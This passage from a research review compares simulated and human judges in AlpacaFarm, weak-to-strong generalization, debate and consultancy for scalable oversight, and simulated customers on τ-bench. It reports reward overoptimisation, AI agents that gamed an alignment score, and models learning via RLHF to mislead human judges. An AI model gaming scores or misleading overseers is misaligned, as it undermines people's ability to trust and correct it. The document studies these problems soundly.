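The comparison of training methods was smaller than it looks in the table. The two models that imitated examples used no preference labels, so they were the same in both versions of the experiment. Only four methods learned from preferences in both versions. Those four ranked in the same order each time, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The team also tried two other methods, but these did poorly during development, and human judges never evaluated them. The experiment could therefore have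 missed a method that works with people but fails in simulation.

Good training settings also did not carry over between human and simulated labels. The team's best penalty for moving away from the starting model was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. All the instructions were simple and single-turn, and every model the team trained started from LLaMA 7B.

### What 65% agreement means

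AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, and a fourth person agreed with that majority on 66%. Using the same majority for both figures avoids the common distortion of comparing a model with a group's average but people only with each other. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), for example, a model's scores matched the average of three human ratings better than individual raters matched each other, probably because averaging removes some of each person's noise.

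Matching a person is still a weak test when people agree so little. AlpacaFarm's raters chose the longer answer 62% of the time, so a program that only counted characters would have matched their choices almost as often as the language models did. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace annotators. In its simulations, a model that labelled at random passed in up to 32% of runs when human agreement was near zero, and in none once agreement reached 0.1 to 0.2. AlpacaFarm's raters agreed enough to rule out a random labeller, but not one that relies on a shortcut such as length.

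Like the human annotators, the simulated annotators favored longer answers, choosing them 64% of the time. They also preferred answers with lists 63% of the time, compared with 69% for people. Dubois and colleagues rightly count this similarity as realism in a simulator, but it also means that both kinds of label can reward the same superficial change. Training the starting model for 40 steps of PPO on human labels raised its average answer length from 278 to 683 characters.

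Longer answers weren't always more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model credited the German people in one sentence. After PPO on simulated labels, the model produced a long history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". The version trained on human labels wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor.

Other groups of readers may not share a model's preferences in style. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether people share model judges' preference for headings, bullets and bold type. Two raters chose the formatted version of an answer 57% of the time over 30 pairs, with a margin of error of 13 points, so they may have had no preference. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that agreement also varies substantially with the model, the dataset, the quality being judged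 and the prompt. AlpacaFarm's 65% agreement is therefore a poor guide to agreement on a different task.

### The decline that a consistent annotator hides

Overoptimisation appeared with both human labels and the noisy pool of 13 simulated annotators. AlpacaFarm also tested a single GPT-4 prompt, set to always give its most likely answer, as both labeller and judge. With this annotator, the win rate never fell, so overoptimisation did not appear. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers also scored much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO. A researcher who relied on this annotator would have trained for too long and picked the wrong method.

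GPT-4 prompts like this one agreed with people at least as well as the pool did, and the best reached 68%. But the single prompt lacked variability. This is to be expected because human evaluators each have their own preferences, whereas one model makes all its own evaluations (*Learning What Evaluators Value*, 2026). Dubois and colleagues measured variance as the share of labels that disagree with the majority of three others from the same source.

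| Source of labels | Variance | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | Not seen |
| 13 annotators, no flips | 0.26 | Not seen |
| Human raters | 0.35 | Seen |
| 13 annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Seen |

The flips mattered much more than the number of annotators. When the team added flips to the single GPT-4 prompt, overoptimisation seemed to appear there too.

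Random flips do the most damage where few labels contain the relevant information, as with the rare points in Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose an odd phrase appears in three of the 10,000 pairs and makes the answer worse each time. If the program flips a quarter of all labels, there is a 16% chance that it reverses at least two of those three, and the reward model may learn that the phrase is good. If it does, choosing the highest-scoring of 1,024 answers is likely to select one with the phrase. More labels would correct the mistake, but with a quarter of them flipped, estimating a preference equally well takes at least four times as many labels as it would with clean ones, so AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy labels were worth at most 2,500 clean ones.

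The match with human results is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AlpacaFarm team tuned the simulator to produce it. They tested flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest of these rates that led to overoptimisation.

Flipping 25% of the labels also makes them more variable than human ones. In a rough calculation that treats every pair as equally uncertain, a variance of 0.26 means that each annotator in the pool makes the pool's usual choice about 80% of the time. Flipping 25% of labels should raise the variance to 0.43, which is what the team measured, while flipping about 11% would match the human variance of 0.35. At 17.5% the variance would be 0.39, already above the human level, yet the win rate did not fall at that rate. Human variability alone is therefore probably not enough to explain the decline with human labels. The human errors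 may have had a pattern, which damages a reward model more than the same number of random flips.

### Why clean labels can also go wrong

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, who found overoptimisation with error-free labels. Their finding suggests that training on labels from the single GPT-4 annotator should have led to overoptimisation too.

One difference is how hard each team optimised. Dubois and colleagues chose among at most 1,024 answers, while Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000. Coste and colleagues, who also used AlpacaFarm's instructions, had trouble seeing the decline with clean labels even at 12,500. Whether the decline appeared also depended on chance, since some of their five reward models led to overoptimisation and at least one did not.

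The reward models also differed in size. AlpacaFarm's had 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest proxy in the 2022 experiments, and larger proxies had been harder to exploit. The most direct evidence comes from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which also used AlpacaFarm data. Its gold model had 8 billion parameters and was trained partly on GPT-4's labels. The proxy was the much smaller TinyLlama, trained on 20,000 pairs relabelled by the gold model. PPO led to overoptimisation sooner than it did with a larger dataset. If the reward model is small, preferences close to GPT-4's can therefore produce the decline without added errors.

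Gao and colleagues used up to 90,000 comparisons and Dubois and colleagues only 10,000, which should have made overoptimisation easier to see in AlpacaFarm, not harder. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the judgements from a single GPT-4 prompt are very easy for a reward model to copy. If those judgements follow a few stable rules, 10,000 examples may be enough to learn them.

In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), an existing reward model replaced the human expert. PPO kept improving with a 3-billion-parameter proxy trained on clean labels, and its final win rate was 74.3%. With a proxy trained on noisy labels, the gold score fell late in training, and the final win rate was 48.7%.

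The most likely explanation is that label errors, a small reward model and a shortage of data all make the turning point come earlier. With the single GPT-4 annotator, the turning point probably lay beyond the range Dubois and colleagues tested. They could have checked by training a much smaller reward model on the same labels or by sampling more answers. Until someone runs such a test, a curve that never falls shows only that optimisation was safe within the tested range.

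### A realistic simulator trains a worse model

Dubois and colleagues also had people judge models trained with each kind of label:

| Training | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| Best of 16 answers, human labels | 51% |
| PPO on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO on labels from the noisy pool | 43% |

AlpacaFarm describes this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. The noisy pool is suited to comparing methods, and the consistent annotator to training a model for use.

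People liked the model trained on the noisy pool's labels no better than the starting model. The simulated judges, however, rated what appears to be the same model higher than the starting model, at 46.8% against 36.7%. Errors in the training labels can't explain the difference, because both kinds of judge evaluated the finished model. Training must have added something that the simulated judges preferred and people did not. AlpacaFarm therefore ranked PPO correctly as a method but overstated how much this PPO model had improved.

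### Disagreement is not a coin toss

Flipping labels at random is still the usual way to imitate human disagreement. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) adopted AlpacaFarm's 25% flip rate to resemble real data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping a fixed share of labels as a standard protocol and uses it to represent labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory".

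Flipping a preference label can simulate an annotator's mistake, but not a difference of opinion. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives an example of such a difference from a public preference dataset, where two annotators compared answers to the question of whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One answer was a firm no, and the other called the matter open. The annotators chose differently, and neither choice looks like a mistake.

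*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons from Anthropic, are noisy. Some of those labels may reflect reasonable minority views rather than errors.

AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated annotators clustered by whether they ran on GPT-4, ChatGPT or Davinci003, so most of their disagreement was between the underlying models. Human raters disagree for other reasons, such as their values or how they read the question, so a pool of models doesn't automatically reproduce their range of views.

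Simulated disagreement would be more realistic if models could predict which answers divide people. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this with models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. Each model estimated the share of people who would choose a given label, and the team compared these estimates with the labels that several people actually gave. One of the five datasets, HelpSteer2, contains preferences between chatbot answers.

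The models predicted disagreement poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.23 between predicted and actual disagreement. On contested pairs, where between a third and half of the raters were in the minority, even the best model's estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, while answering "50%" every time would have been off by at most 17.

Two small networks trained on human labels came within 9 and 11 points on the contested pairs. But on a random sample of HelpSteer2, their predictions were almost uncorrelated with actual disagreement, so they may just have learned to answer close to 50%.

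Newer kinds of model aren't necessarily better at this. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did worse on contested items than their conventional counterparts in 82% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where the two kinds of model differed and found that in 85%, the reasoning model's answer relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way. Increasing model size improved predictions of the majority's choice more reliably than predictions of disagreement. A stronger model could therefore raise the agreement rate and still be a poor substitute for a varied group of people.

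Models also predicted disagreement better when the prompt asked directly for a percentage than when researchers sampled ten answers and counted them. AlpacaFarm drew single answers at random, which is closer to the weaker method. A later simulator could prompt the model for the percentage first and use it as the probability when drawing each label, so that its simulated annotators disagree mainly on pairs that people disagree about.

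### Simulation first, people second

Simulated annotators can also help researchers decide what to test on people. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) designed a labelling screen that breaks two long answers into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links those that match. To test the idea cheaply, they had a language model score either the whole answers or the separate claims, then turned the scores into choices with the formula B-Pref uses for its noisy teacher.

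In the simulation, the full version of the method improved accuracy at every level of reliability, and all versions helped when reliability was low (β below 2). The researchers then recruited 160 people, who each made five comparisons with the new screen and five with an ordinary one. Accuracy was 66.3% with the new screen and 61.6% without it, and the gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among people who were less than fully certain. Both results agreed in direction with the simulation.

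The simulation could not show that people took 18 seconds longer per comparison with the new screen, or that some found the additional information distracting. The simulated annotators also gave every claim equal attention, whereas people read selectively. Accuracy here means agreement with the existing labels in HH-RLHF. If as many of those labels are wrong as the 39% estimate suggests, some of the "errors" on either screen may have been better judgements than the labels.

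### Annotators that have been switched off

AlpacaFarm's reliance on commercial models makes it hard to repeat. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, gives these dates for the versions named in the AlpacaFarm paper:

| Model | Version | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci003 | text-davinci-003 | 4 January 2024 |
| ChatGPT | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 13 September 2024 |
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 |

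Four of AlpacaFarm's annotators used Davinci003, which also wrote the answers that the team compared every model against. OpenAI retired Davinci003 within a year of AlpacaFarm's release. Researchers can still reuse the published labels and Davinci003's saved answers, but they can't send the answers from a new training method to the original set of 13 annotators. OpenAI offers some developers continued access to retired models through dedicated capacity, but this does little to give the field a shared standard.

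Running the same prompts on newer models creates a different set of annotators, because the underlying model was the largest source of variation in the original pool. The rank correlation of 0.98 was measured, and the 25% flip rate chosen, with the old pool, so a new one needs its own comparison with people. With downloadable models, such as those Banerjee and colleagues used, that comparison would at least stay valid. At AlpacaFarm's prices, the human annotation would cost $3,000 for 10,000 training labels and $242 for each model that people grade, or about $5,400 in total for ten models.

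## Weaker models in place of human overseers

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators replaced people who could judge the answers themselves. A harder problem is how people could supervise an AI system whose work they can't check, such as a million-line program. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. When the experiments began, nobody had a general system more capable than people to test these procedures on, so many researchers used a small language model as the overseer and a larger one as the system to be supervised.

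In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) kept people in the weaker role, giving them difficult tasks and an unreliable chatbot to consult. The participants did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it. They must have rejected some of its wrong answers, because accepting everything it wrote would only have matched its performance. But such studies need new participants for every variation, whereas a small model can play the overseer thousands of times a day.

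### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this substitution into a simple experiment. It has three steps:

1. The team trains a small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. The teacher then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. The team trains a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
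3. The team trains another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half, of the gap, but it still makes two and a half times as many errors as the ceiling model. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 62%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes the score by 0.5.

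A student model won't necessarily outperform its teacher, because training rewards it for matching every label, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it would copy the teacher exactly and do no better. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better than this because a large model has already learned a great deal from its pretraining text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some grasp of whether code follows an instruction. The labels then only need to indicate which question the model should answer, and they can do that even if a few are wrong.

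### Language tasks, chess and chatbot answers

The team used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The models did three kinds of task: answering 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot answers a human rater chose.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Most successful change |
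|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Chatbot answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the answers without labels: 10 to 20 points more |

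The confidence method replaces each weak label with a mixture of that label and the student's current prediction, rounded to 1 (true) or 0 (false). For the largest students, the weight on the student's prediction rises to 0.75. If the teacher gives a statement a 20% chance of being true and the student's prediction rounds to 1, the new target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. Training then strengthens the student's prediction instead of reversing it. This helps if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher, but for smaller students the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

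The chatbot task is the closest of the three to how companies train their products, and it had the poorest results. Human raters supplied the labels that counted as correct, but random errors in the labels used for grading can't explain the low share. If a fifth of those labels were flipped at random, accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% would be measured as 56%, 65% and 74%, and the share would still be one half. Burns and colleagues don't explain why the results differed between tasks.

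Students learned the teacher's mistakes as training went on. When the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy on the chatbot task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on that task and 15 on the language questions. But finding that point requires correct labels, which people wouldn't have if they couldn't judge the system's work. The team also checked its methods against correct labels many times during development, though it held out GPT-4 and about half the language tasks for later tests.

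### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues name two important ways in which their experiment differs from the problem it represents, and the more serious one concerns the teacher's errors. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so a very capable one will probably be good at predicting what people think, including what they get wrong. If people train it, it may learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the best answer it has. By contrast, GPT-4 was not pretrained to predict a small model's mistakes, and in the experiments larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did. The recovered shares may therefore be higher than they would be with human teachers.

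The team tested this concern by making the teacher trivially easy to copy, adding its verdict to every question in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The share recovered on the language tasks fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 5% with the confidence method. This is an extreme case, because the student didn't have to work out the teacher's opinion. But it shows that the main result depends on how hard the teacher's errors are to predict, as well as on how many there are.

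Another test kept the error rate constant and changed only the pattern of errors. When the team flipped correct labels at random, students became much more accurate than their labels, as expected from the experiments with scripted teachers. When the teacher was a simple classifier that used only some of the information available to the student, the student could reproduce the teacher's rule exactly and hardly improved on it. When the wrong labels fell on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a small model's errors. Some human errors follow rules about as simple as question length.

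The problems that are hard for small models also differ from those that are hard for people. Burns and colleagues note that a chess puzzle can be easy for people and hard for a model, or the reverse. They compared three measures of difficulty (GPT-4's estimates, human ratings and weak models' confidence) and found that these agreed more closely on mathematics problems than on some language tasks. A small model may therefore be as accurate as a person but make mistakes on different questions.

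Using a single model family may widen this difference. *CritICL* (2026) compared how often weak and strong models made various kinds of reasoning mistakes, and found that profiles were similar within a family but much less so between families. A small GPT model may therefore share many of GPT-4's weaknesses that a person wouldn't. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. A student model is unlikely to correct a mistake it would make itself, so human mistakes might be easier for it to correct, even if they are also easier to predict.

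The other difference that Burns and colleagues name is that the student, GPT-4, had probably seen questions much like those in the language tasks, with good human answers, during pretraining. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out. The team tried to remove this advantage in a test with image models, using a student that had learned from pictures without category labels. The teacher identified 56.6% of pictures correctly. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering 42% of the gap between teacher and ceiling. This result weakens the objection, although people can name the objects in these pictures.

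### People as the weak teachers

Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results with people as teachers, such as third graders. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes fairly close, using adults on a task they do poorly. Five annotators tried to tell from blog posts whether the writer was a man or a woman. They were right 60% of the time on the test posts, while a language model given correct examples reached 80%. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels instead did not bring out its full ability.

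This result can't be fairly compared with the experiments with model teachers, although it looks worse. The annotators labelled only 48 examples for the prompt and got 53.8% of them right, so about 22 labels were wrong. Labels that close to chance give the model very little information about which question it should answer, whether they come from people or a model. The test also used prompts, whereas Burns and colleagues mostly retrained their students. A fair comparison would give one student labels from people and another labels from an equally accurate small model.

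The researchers' own method used no labels. It searched for answers that the model itself judged consistent, and it matched the result obtained with correct examples. It failed, however, when the right answer depended on the researchers' private taste in poems, which had to do with the sun and which the model had no way to guess. The hope behind weak-to-strong training is that a strong model already has the concept its teacher is trying to convey, and that may be false for personal preferences. An overseer who wants something unusual has to communicate it, and a student model that overrules her labels could discard that information.

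Some newer methods can't be tried with human teachers because they rely on a model's internal activations, and researchers have no equivalent for a person. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a small network uses the teacher model's activations to predict which of its labels are correct, and the student trains only on those. The method could still be useful where one model trains another, but as a simulation of human oversight, it gives the experimenter information that a project with human overseers would lack.

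### Debate with human and model judges

Other experiments try to help the overseer judge better. In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers hope the debaters will expose each other's false claims, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

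Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested both procedures with model and human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had two possible answers. Only the debaters could read the story, but a program showed the judges which quotations were genuine. The strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive.

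| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The three conditions ranked in the same order with both kinds of judge, so the main conclusion held when people replaced the models. But debate's advantage over consultancy was more than twice as large with model judges (22 points) as with people (10 points), mostly because people coped far better with a consultant who might be lying. An experiment with model judges alone would therefore have overstated debate's advantage for human judges.

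Debate also closed more of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it for human judges than for model judges. A model judge with the full text was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered about 60% of the gap for models. An earlier study had found that human readers with the text were right 89% of the time. Khan and colleagues chose only clear questions, so human accuracy with the text lies between 89% and 100% here. Debate therefore recovered between 97% of the human gap, at the lower figure, and 70%, at the higher. These figures are approximate because the human judges without help answered 24 questions, while those who read debates or consultancies answered a different 47.

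Several further findings can be compared across the two kinds of judge:

- **Stronger debaters.** More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts from model judges. People were also less accurate when weaker models debated.
- **Questions from the judge.** Letting a model judge question the debaters lowered its accuracy. People did equally well with and without questions.
- **Confidence.** Model judges were too sure of themselves, and sometimes stayed more than 98% confident when the answers swapped places and they changed their choice. People were less sure than they should have been.
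- **Voting.** Taking the majority of several votes helped both in debate. In consultancy it helped people but slightly lowered the accuracy of a model.

The difference in voting probably arises because different people cast the human votes, while a single model cast all the model votes. A researcher who had tested voting only on a model would have wrongly advised against using it for consultancy.

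People and models may also find different arguments persuasive. Khan and colleagues gave debaters Elo ratings based on how often model judges sided with each. A version of Claude 2.1 rated 139 points higher than a version of GPT-3.5, which means that model judges should prefer it about 69% of the time. Human judges found the right answer almost equally often whichever model debated. This is only indirect evidence, because the human experiment didn't measure which model the judges found more convincing. But it matters for training, because a debater that learns to win over a model judge may learn tricks that don't work on people, or fail to learn ones that do.

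The human judges were not typical, because the team trained 30 and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their choices best. They were weaker than the debaters only in that they hadn't read the story, so the experiment can't show whether people could follow an argument about a subject beyond their understanding. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that early debates in which people both argued and judged had not significantly improved accuracy on the same kind of reading task.

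### When the judge lacks skill, not information

Kenton and colleagues used only models as judges and tested a wider range of gaps, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science.

Debate again led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy across the tasks. It also beat unaided judgement on texts that the judge couldn't read, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But a judge who could simply read the text did better still. On text questions where debaters and judge had the same information, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone:

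| Judge | Effect of debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The middle two judges are the most informative, since Gemma may have been too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. Their results suggest that debate helps much less when a judge lacks skill than when it lacks information. This experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of people. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges did badly partly because companies train chatbots to answer questions and rarely to judge arguments. People might gain more from debate because they have plenty of experience of hearing two sides, or less if the argument is long and technical and they lose patience with it.

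The team also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as it might in practice. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Under consultancy, the judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. In debate, they rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected a few more right ones. These judges were less discerning than the people in the 2022 chatbot study, who did better than their adviser, although the tasks were different.

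*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar trade-off with GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges of claims about Covid and the climate. The judges became much more accurate when a consultant argued for the truth and much less accurate when one argued against it. Debate was safer, especially for the smaller judge. The researchers also examined how people's existing beliefs about Covid affected their accuracy. The reading task can't reveal this source of error, because few people have strong views about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story.

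Even a model that agrees well with people may score by a different standard. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared human and model ratings of debate speeches. Some models agreed with the human raters as closely as the raters agreed with one another, but the strong models tended to give lower scores. This does no harm if the scores are only used to rank speeches, but it would change the result if a speech had to reach a fixed score.

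Human judges have weaknesses of their own that training can exploit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that people judging under time pressure can approve more of a model's wrong answers after it has been trained on a stand-in for human approval.

### Newer models in the same roles

Models have improved greatly since 2023, but much of the later work still substitutes a model for the human overseer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, uses weaker language models as judges.

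Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used the original teacher-and-student design, with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. Two researchers spent seven days refining earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat data. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

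This is a large improvement on the 10% that was typical for chatbot answers in 2023, but the models and data were different. The agents could send their attempts to a server that returned the share recovered, which it could calculate only because it held the correct labels. People overseeing a system they can't check would have no such server. A long search for a high score also tends to find methods that suit one test. Anthropic reports that the agents sometimes gamed the score in ways it hadn't foreseen, and according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results "vanished in production".

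A stronger model can also take the human overseer's place. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study tasks whose outputs experts can judge but have little time to review, such as writing short stories and planning research. The "expert" in their experiments is always a language model. Claude Opus 4.1 graded stories by the small model Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. This reverses the arrangement in Burns and colleagues' work, where the overseer is the weaker model.

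Ye and Benton trained a second small model to imitate the expert's written comments and scores, used it to reward the writer, and periodically collected new comments from the expert. They also report the share of a gap recovered, but their ceiling is the writer's performance when the expert scores everything. Their best method reached that ceiling with a third of the expert's gradings for stories and a tenth for research plans. Without training on the expert's feedback, the small grader recovered only 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans.

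The savings would be valuable if they held for human experts, whose time costs far more than a model's. As with a gold reward model, though, another language model may be easier for a small model to imitate than a person is. Opus 4.1's scores were fairly consistent, typically varying by 4 or 5 points out of 100 when it scored the same story repeatedly. Human experts would also disagree with one another about what makes a story good.

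## Subjective ratings: simulated users and simulated experts

Some questions have no answer key, such as which of two disagreeing experts is right about a story, whether a helpline was pleasant to deal with, or which of two research plans is more promising. To judge how well a language model stands in for people on such questions, researchers compare its answers with people's and use the agreement among people as the standard. Two teams did this in 2026, one for models that played customers and the other for models that judged research proposals. In both cases, the models fell well short of the human standard.

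### Customers who never lose patience

A simulated user is a language model that plays the person talking to an AI system, and often rates the conversation afterwards. τ-bench (tau-bench), a test for customer-service agents, uses one. The simulated customer gets a written goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and the agent can search and change an airline's or shop's database. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the expected result.

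In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 participants online to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of participants each covered every task, so the team could compare people with one another as well as with the 31 language models that played the same customers. After each conversation, the participants reported whether the agent had completed the task and rated it on six measures: its efficiency, the number of questions it asked, the effort of answering them, how human it seemed, how well the conversation flowed, and whether they would use it again.

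The team combined the results into an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four describe the customer's behaviour, one compares how often the agent succeeds, and one compares the ratings. Each behavioural score averages several measures, and each measure uses the formula

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the model's figure and H the human one. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives 200 × 15.3 / 64.3, or 48. Only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives 7.

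The table shows the scores for people, the best simulator overall, and whichever of the 16 simulators in the main results scored best on each part.

| Part of the index | People against people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Best on this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Information per turn | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 (GPT-5 mini) |
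| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 (GPT-5.1) |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 (GPT-4o) |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 (Claude 3 Haiku) |
| Whole index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

The human score of 97.4 for ratings looks too high. Adjacent answers on a five-option question are 25 points apart, so this score would mean that strangers, each rating their own conversation, gave the same answer about nine times in ten. The team may have compared group averages for people but single ratings for the models. If the true human score were only 78.3, the human index would still be 89.5, so the overall gap would remain but the gap in ratings would disappear.

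Most of the differences in behaviour between simulators and people made the agent's job easier. People tended to mention a return and a first name and wait to be asked for the rest, while simulators often gave the full name, email address, order number and date at once. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gave an average of 4.8 such details per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. When a conversation went badly, people complained, while GPT-4o more often made a polite new suggestion. It changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. These counts are approximate because they come from matching words and phrases, and they don't show that an error by the agent caused the reaction.

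The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. It did worse with the four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people than with humans, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following their role instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

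An easy simulated customer probably helps some agents more than others, which would bias a comparison between them. An agent that is good at asking for missing details gains nothing from that skill when the customer volunteers everything, so the simulator could hide its advantage over a worse agent. The experiment doesn't test this, because it compares simulators rather than agents.

The simulators' ratings were also too generous. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on average than they did, more than half the length of the scale, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. Researchers can't correct its ratings by subtracting one constant, because it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

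τ-bench's own check of the database bore almost no relation to what the participants thought. They judged the agent successful in 67% of the conversations that passed the check and 70.6% of those that failed it. Zhou and colleagues take this as a weakness of the automatic check, and it certainly can't tell a correct refusal from a completed booking. But a customer can't see the database. If an agent promises a refund and sends it to the wrong card, the customer will leave satisfied and the program will be right. Whether the refund arrived is a matter of fact, and only the other ratings are truly subjective.

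The human participants were also acting, which limits their value as a standard. With no flight to catch and no money at stake, they may have been more patient than real customers. Describing the differences to a model was not enough to make it more lifelike overall. When the team gave GPT-5 mini a prompt based on its findings, some of the model's habits moved closer to people's, but its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Seshadri and colleagues (2026), whom Zhou and colleagues cite, studied demographic differences on τ-bench's shop tasks and also call simulated users unreliable proxies for human ones.

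### Experts who agree half the time

An expert reviewing a research proposal has a harder task than a customer saying whether she would use a service again, because the expert has to estimate the value of work that nobody has done yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models predict such expert judgements. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four of them read each proposal, first working alone, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores.

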